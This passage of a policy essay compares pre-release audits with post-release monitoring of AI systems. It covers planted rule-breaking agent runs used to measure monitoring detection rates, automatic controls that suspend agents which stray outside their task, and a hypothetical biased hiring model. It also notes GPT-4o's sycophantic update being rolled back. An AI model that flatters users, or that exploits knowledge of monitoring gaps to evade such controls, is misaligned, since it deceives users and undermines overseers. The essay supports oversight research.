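*Frontier AI Auditing* has the most detailed plan for repeat audits. It proposes that findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the developer's certificate until a review was complete. Information security and aviation already have versions of this system.

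The EU's Code also requires signatories to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if serious incidents or near misses suggest that a model's risks are unacceptable. But each developer judges this itself, and the Code doesn't specify how many incidents would require an early reassessment. Brundage and his co-authors acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should require a new certificate.

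An auditor and a developer could agree on a threshold for a new audit before the system is released, when neither knows whom it will favour. For instance, the auditor might return if complaints per 10,000 uses double for a month and total at least 50. Without an agreed threshold, they would have to argue about a rise in complaints after it happened, when the developer would have the most reason to say it didn't matter.

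Having too many triggers would waste time on false alarms. If an auditor checked 50 indicators every week and each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the auditor would get about 26 false alarms a year. The auditor could respond to an alarm by repeating only the relevant tests, then start a full audit if those tests confirmed the problem.

### Checking the monitoring

A low incident count can mean that a model behaves well or that its developer isn't looking for incidents. An audit is probably the best way to tell which is true, so this link is the most useful of the four.

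One way to estimate how many incidents a developer's monitoring misses is to plant some. The auditor could stage 50 agent runs that break the rules, hide them among ordinary runs and count how many the monitoring catches. If it catches 40, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. If the developer had found 200 real incidents that year, a detection rate of 80% would suggest that the true total might be around 250. This estimate would be too low if real incidents were harder to spot than the planted ones, so the auditor should also read a random sample of runs that the monitoring did not flag.

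*Frontier AI Auditing* lists incident response among the things auditors should examine in depth, perhaps once or twice a year, and proposes sampling logs at random for the highest levels of assurance. The American agencies' voluntary October practices also call for developers to work with independent auditors. In Illinois, the annual audit may cover monitoring if the developer has promised it in its published framework. No law appears to require planted tests.

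The auditor also needs records to check. The preamble to the EU's Code warns that companies may have lost or overwritten relevant information by the time they learn of an incident. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that a company may be unable to reconstruct exposure if it did not count uses from the start. An audit before release should therefore check what the developer will record afterwards. According to act legal, the Code requires signatories to keep their documentation on serious incidents for at least five years, so later auditors should have records to examine.

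### A hypothetical hiring tool

In a hypothetical case, a software firm starts selling a CV-screening tool in the EU in January 2028, after the rules for high-risk recruitment systems begin to apply. It has voluntarily hired an auditor, who will return if the complaint rate doubles for a month. On May 1, the firm replaces the model behind the tool.

| | April (old model) | May (new model) |
|---|---|---|
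| Applications | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Complaints | 80 | 300 |
| Complaints per 10,000 applications | 2 | 6 |

If a thousand employers use the tool, most receive no complaints in May, so none is likely to see a pattern. The software firm can see one only if somebody combines the complaints. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes a reporting system that collects problems from people affected by an AI system and combines their reports to evaluate the AI and prompt action. In this example, a national equality body runs such a reporting system and sends the totals to the firm, which notices at the end of May that the complaint rate has tripled.

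The firm calls back its auditor and warns the model's developer. It does not yet have to tell the government, because a rise in complaints is not in itself a serious incident. It must report to the national market surveillance authority once it establishes at least a reasonable likelihood that the tool led to a breach of anti-discrimination law. The authority then informs the equality body.

The auditor first considers two ordinary explanations. The firm may have made it easier to complain, or a large employer may have told the tool to reject more people. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) warns that incorrect use can make a model perform so badly that people judge the model itself unsafe. Neither explanation fits this case.

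The auditor then runs the same 20,000 stored CVs through both models. The old model recommends rejecting 60% of both men and women, while the new one recommends rejecting 60% of men and 66% of women. When the auditor removes career breaks from the CVs, the difference disappears. The new model penalises career breaks, which are more common on the women's CVs.

If women submitted half of May's applications, the change produced about 15,000 extra recommendations to reject women. Even if every complaint that month came from one of these women, 98% of them did not complain. Finding out how many recruiters followed the advice would require the employers' records.

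The firm now has enough evidence to report, so it sends the report and preserves a copy of the new version for any investigation. Then it moves every customer back to the old model and tells employers which applications to read again. If the developer had already retired the old model, the firm would have to switch off the tool's recommendations until it had a repaired version.

The next audit includes pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career break, and the breaks vary in length and reason. The auditor tests the repaired model on CVs that neither company has seen. The auditor also recommends that the firm, with help from employers, compare its weekly recommendations for men and women. This would give earlier warning than complaints, and would probably have revealed the problem within days.

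This example depends on several things that companies rarely have today, including an auditor for the screening tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers the developers of the most capable models, not firms that only build products on them. Brundage and his co-authors say that these products need separate checks for particular industries and uses.

### Audits and monitoring compared

The law sometimes gives regulators more influence after release than before it, contrary to an assumption behind the case for audits. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, access general-purpose models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It has no comparable system for approving these models before release. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according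 to the National Law Review, but this is a small sum for the largest developers.

Costs are harder to compare because nobody has published the full cost of both methods for the same model. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) assume that some audits will need up to a dozen people to gather evidence about a single threat.

| | Audit before release | Monitoring after release |
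|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before customers depend on the system; covers one version | From the first day of use; people may already have come to harm |
| Harms detected | Dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards, poor internal controls | Unexpected uses, faults common enough to produce a pattern, bias across many users |
| Evidence produced | Repeatable tests, documents and interviews | Incident rates, trends and individual cases; seldom proof of cause without further tests |
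| Legal leverage | Very strong if the law requires approval; weak if testing is voluntary | Recalls and fines in the EU; mostly fines in California |
| Cost | Specialists' time for each major version | Continuous recording and analysis, plus investigations |
| Typical failure | The model passes, then people use it in ways nobody tested | Victims do not report harm, or nobody acts on the reports |

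Audits before release and monitoring after release fail for different reasons, so a government gains more by combining them than by doing twice as much of one. In the hiring example, a second audit before release would probably also have missed the fault if its auditors had not thought of career breaks.

### Whether governments have the capacity

California's budget papers are a rare record of what a state plans to spend on this work. The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 included two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services to set up channels for incident reports and confidential risk summaries, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). It also included eight positions and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice to implement SB 53. By comparison, the Office of Emergency Services would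 have 1,914 positions in all, and it was to get three positions and $668,000 to help local governments plan for pets in evacuations.

The combination of audits and monitoring described here would need many more staff than an inbox that receives a few reports a year, which two people may be able to run. If an agency received 1,000 reports a year and spent eight hours on each, it would need about five full-time staff just to read and sort them. If 20 of those reports each required three investigators for six weeks, it would need about eight more. These figures don't include the people who would analyse usage data or supervise auditors.

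*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues, describes a division of work that could keep the government's share manageable. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies verify their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Singer and colleagues say that how California sorts incident reports is one of the early choices that will shape its risk management for years. With so few staff, though, the state would have to take companies' claims on trust far more often than it could verify them.

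Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes, mostly American, to estimate how many people a public body would need to audit advanced AI. They found that public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the potential harm was severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive, and companies' claims were expensive to verify. They counted about 1,800 public staff for auditing in aviation and 1,200 for medical devices, but fewer than 30 for company accounts, where private firms do most of the work. They concluded that a public body for AI might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU.

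That conclusion is plausible, but the calculation is very rough. The researchers scaled each regime's staffing to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, which they put at $25 billion. This method turned 40 staff who work on cybersecurity at nuclear plants into an estimate of 1,250 to 2,000 for AI, and 1,200 staff for medical devices into 100 to 200. The number of audits also depends more on how many developers and models there are than on how much money they make, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Their study describes how governments organise auditing and does not assess which arrangements keep people safest.

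The proposed division of labour is more useful than the headcount. Public bodies would run the most sensitive tests, such as those that need access to a model's internals or concern national security. Under public supervision, private auditors would do most reviews of company governance and security, as well as standard tests that need no special access. In the aviation and medical device regimes, 70–90% of the public staff were technical specialists, so a government could not fill these posts by moving general administrators from other departments.

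### Which agency should receive the data

One body should probably receive all incident reports, because a fault in a widely used model may first appear as one complaint to a bank regulator and another to a hospital regulator. AI safety institutes have the right technical skills, but sector regulators know more about the harm and usually have the power to act. The central body could sort the reports, pass each to the right regulator within a fixed time and record what the regulator did.

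Usage data could stay with a statistical office, which already has rules for protecting commercial figures. To learn whether complaints about hiring tools had risen faster than use of the tools, the central body could ask the office for a complaint rate instead of each company's customer numbers. A law would have to allow this exchange, since agencies often cannot share information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for.

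Monitoring by companies will still leave gaps. Under the preamble to the EU's AI Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, this monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data from police forces and other law enforcement authorities that use the companies' systems. A government that wants to know how often an AI system used by police makes mistakes therefore needs a separate body with permission to examine that data.

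### Avoiding dependence on industry

Governments will depend on AI companies for data, money and staff. They can rely less on companies for data by letting auditors take their own random samples of logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors, like financial auditors, draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds information without a good reason.

Funding audits is harder. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues recommend a mix of public budgets and industry fees. If the fees went into a common fund and a public body chose each company's auditor, an auditor would have little to gain by pleasing the company it was checking. Brundage and his co-authors also want auditors to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other fields often limit each client to 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees, but Brundage and his co-authors doubt that this would work in an industry with so few frontier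 developers.

Companies, auditors and governments all hire from the same small group of specialists. Since working on the Carnegie report, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the report's advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These moves are not evidence of bias, and governments need people with this expertise, but an official who hopes to work for a developer soon may hesitate to order a recall. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and governments could apply the same rule to their own staff. However, if the waiting periods were too long, specialists might refuse to work for governments.

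A large government could probably run both audits before release and monitoring after it for a few frontier developers and one or two high-risk uses, such as hiring. It could start by requiring developers to report complaint rates calculated in the same way and to undergo a yearly test of whether their monitoring catches a planted problem. A small country would do better to share an auditing body with other countries.

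### What a government can do about a dangerous model

When a company hosts a model, it can correct a problem in several ways:

- **Limit access.** The host can close accounts, block a kind of request, disable a tool or reserve the model for approved customers. This does the least damage to other users, but determined attackers may open new accounts.
- **Roll back.** The host can send requests to an earlier version, as OpenAI did after its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Rolling back can also restore old faults and break products that customers have built on the new version.
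- **Withdraw the model.** This is the surest way to stop further use through the host, but also the most disruptive. A hospital that relies on the model for triage needs a replacement before the host switches it off.

Officials need legal powers to order any of these. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law doesn't provide for an emergency response. If Congress copied it, the federal government could learn that a catastrophe was about to happen and lack the authority to act. The group campaigns for stricter regulation, but its objection is sound, because an incident report only helps in an emergency if someone can respond to it.

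Even full legal powers do little against very fast harms. If the number of machines infected by AI-powered malware doubled every 20 minutes, the malware would spread from one machine to more than 250,000 in six hours. A company that reported the attack within 24 hours would still have met the strictest deadline in the American state laws. Under the EU's Code, developers consider whether a risk could materialise faster than anyone can reduce it and whether the damage would be hard to reverse, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. For these risks, the host needs automatic controls, such as one that suspends an agent when it contacts a machine outside its task. An auditor can test these controls before release by giving an agent a reason to do something they should stop.

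Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can stop distributing them and cloud companies can stop hosting them, but neither can delete the copies on other people's machines. Researchers are developing ways to embed identifiable patterns in a model's output, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes as a form of "model forensics". Such patterns could help investigators identify which model caused a harm, but they would not stop anyone from using it again.

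A developer could offer a new model only through a hosted service for several months, then have an auditor use the incidents from that period to decide whether publishing the weights would be safe. The host could still roll the model back during the trial. But the trial would reveal little about what people could do after removing the safeguards, so the auditor would have to test that separately before the developer released the weights.
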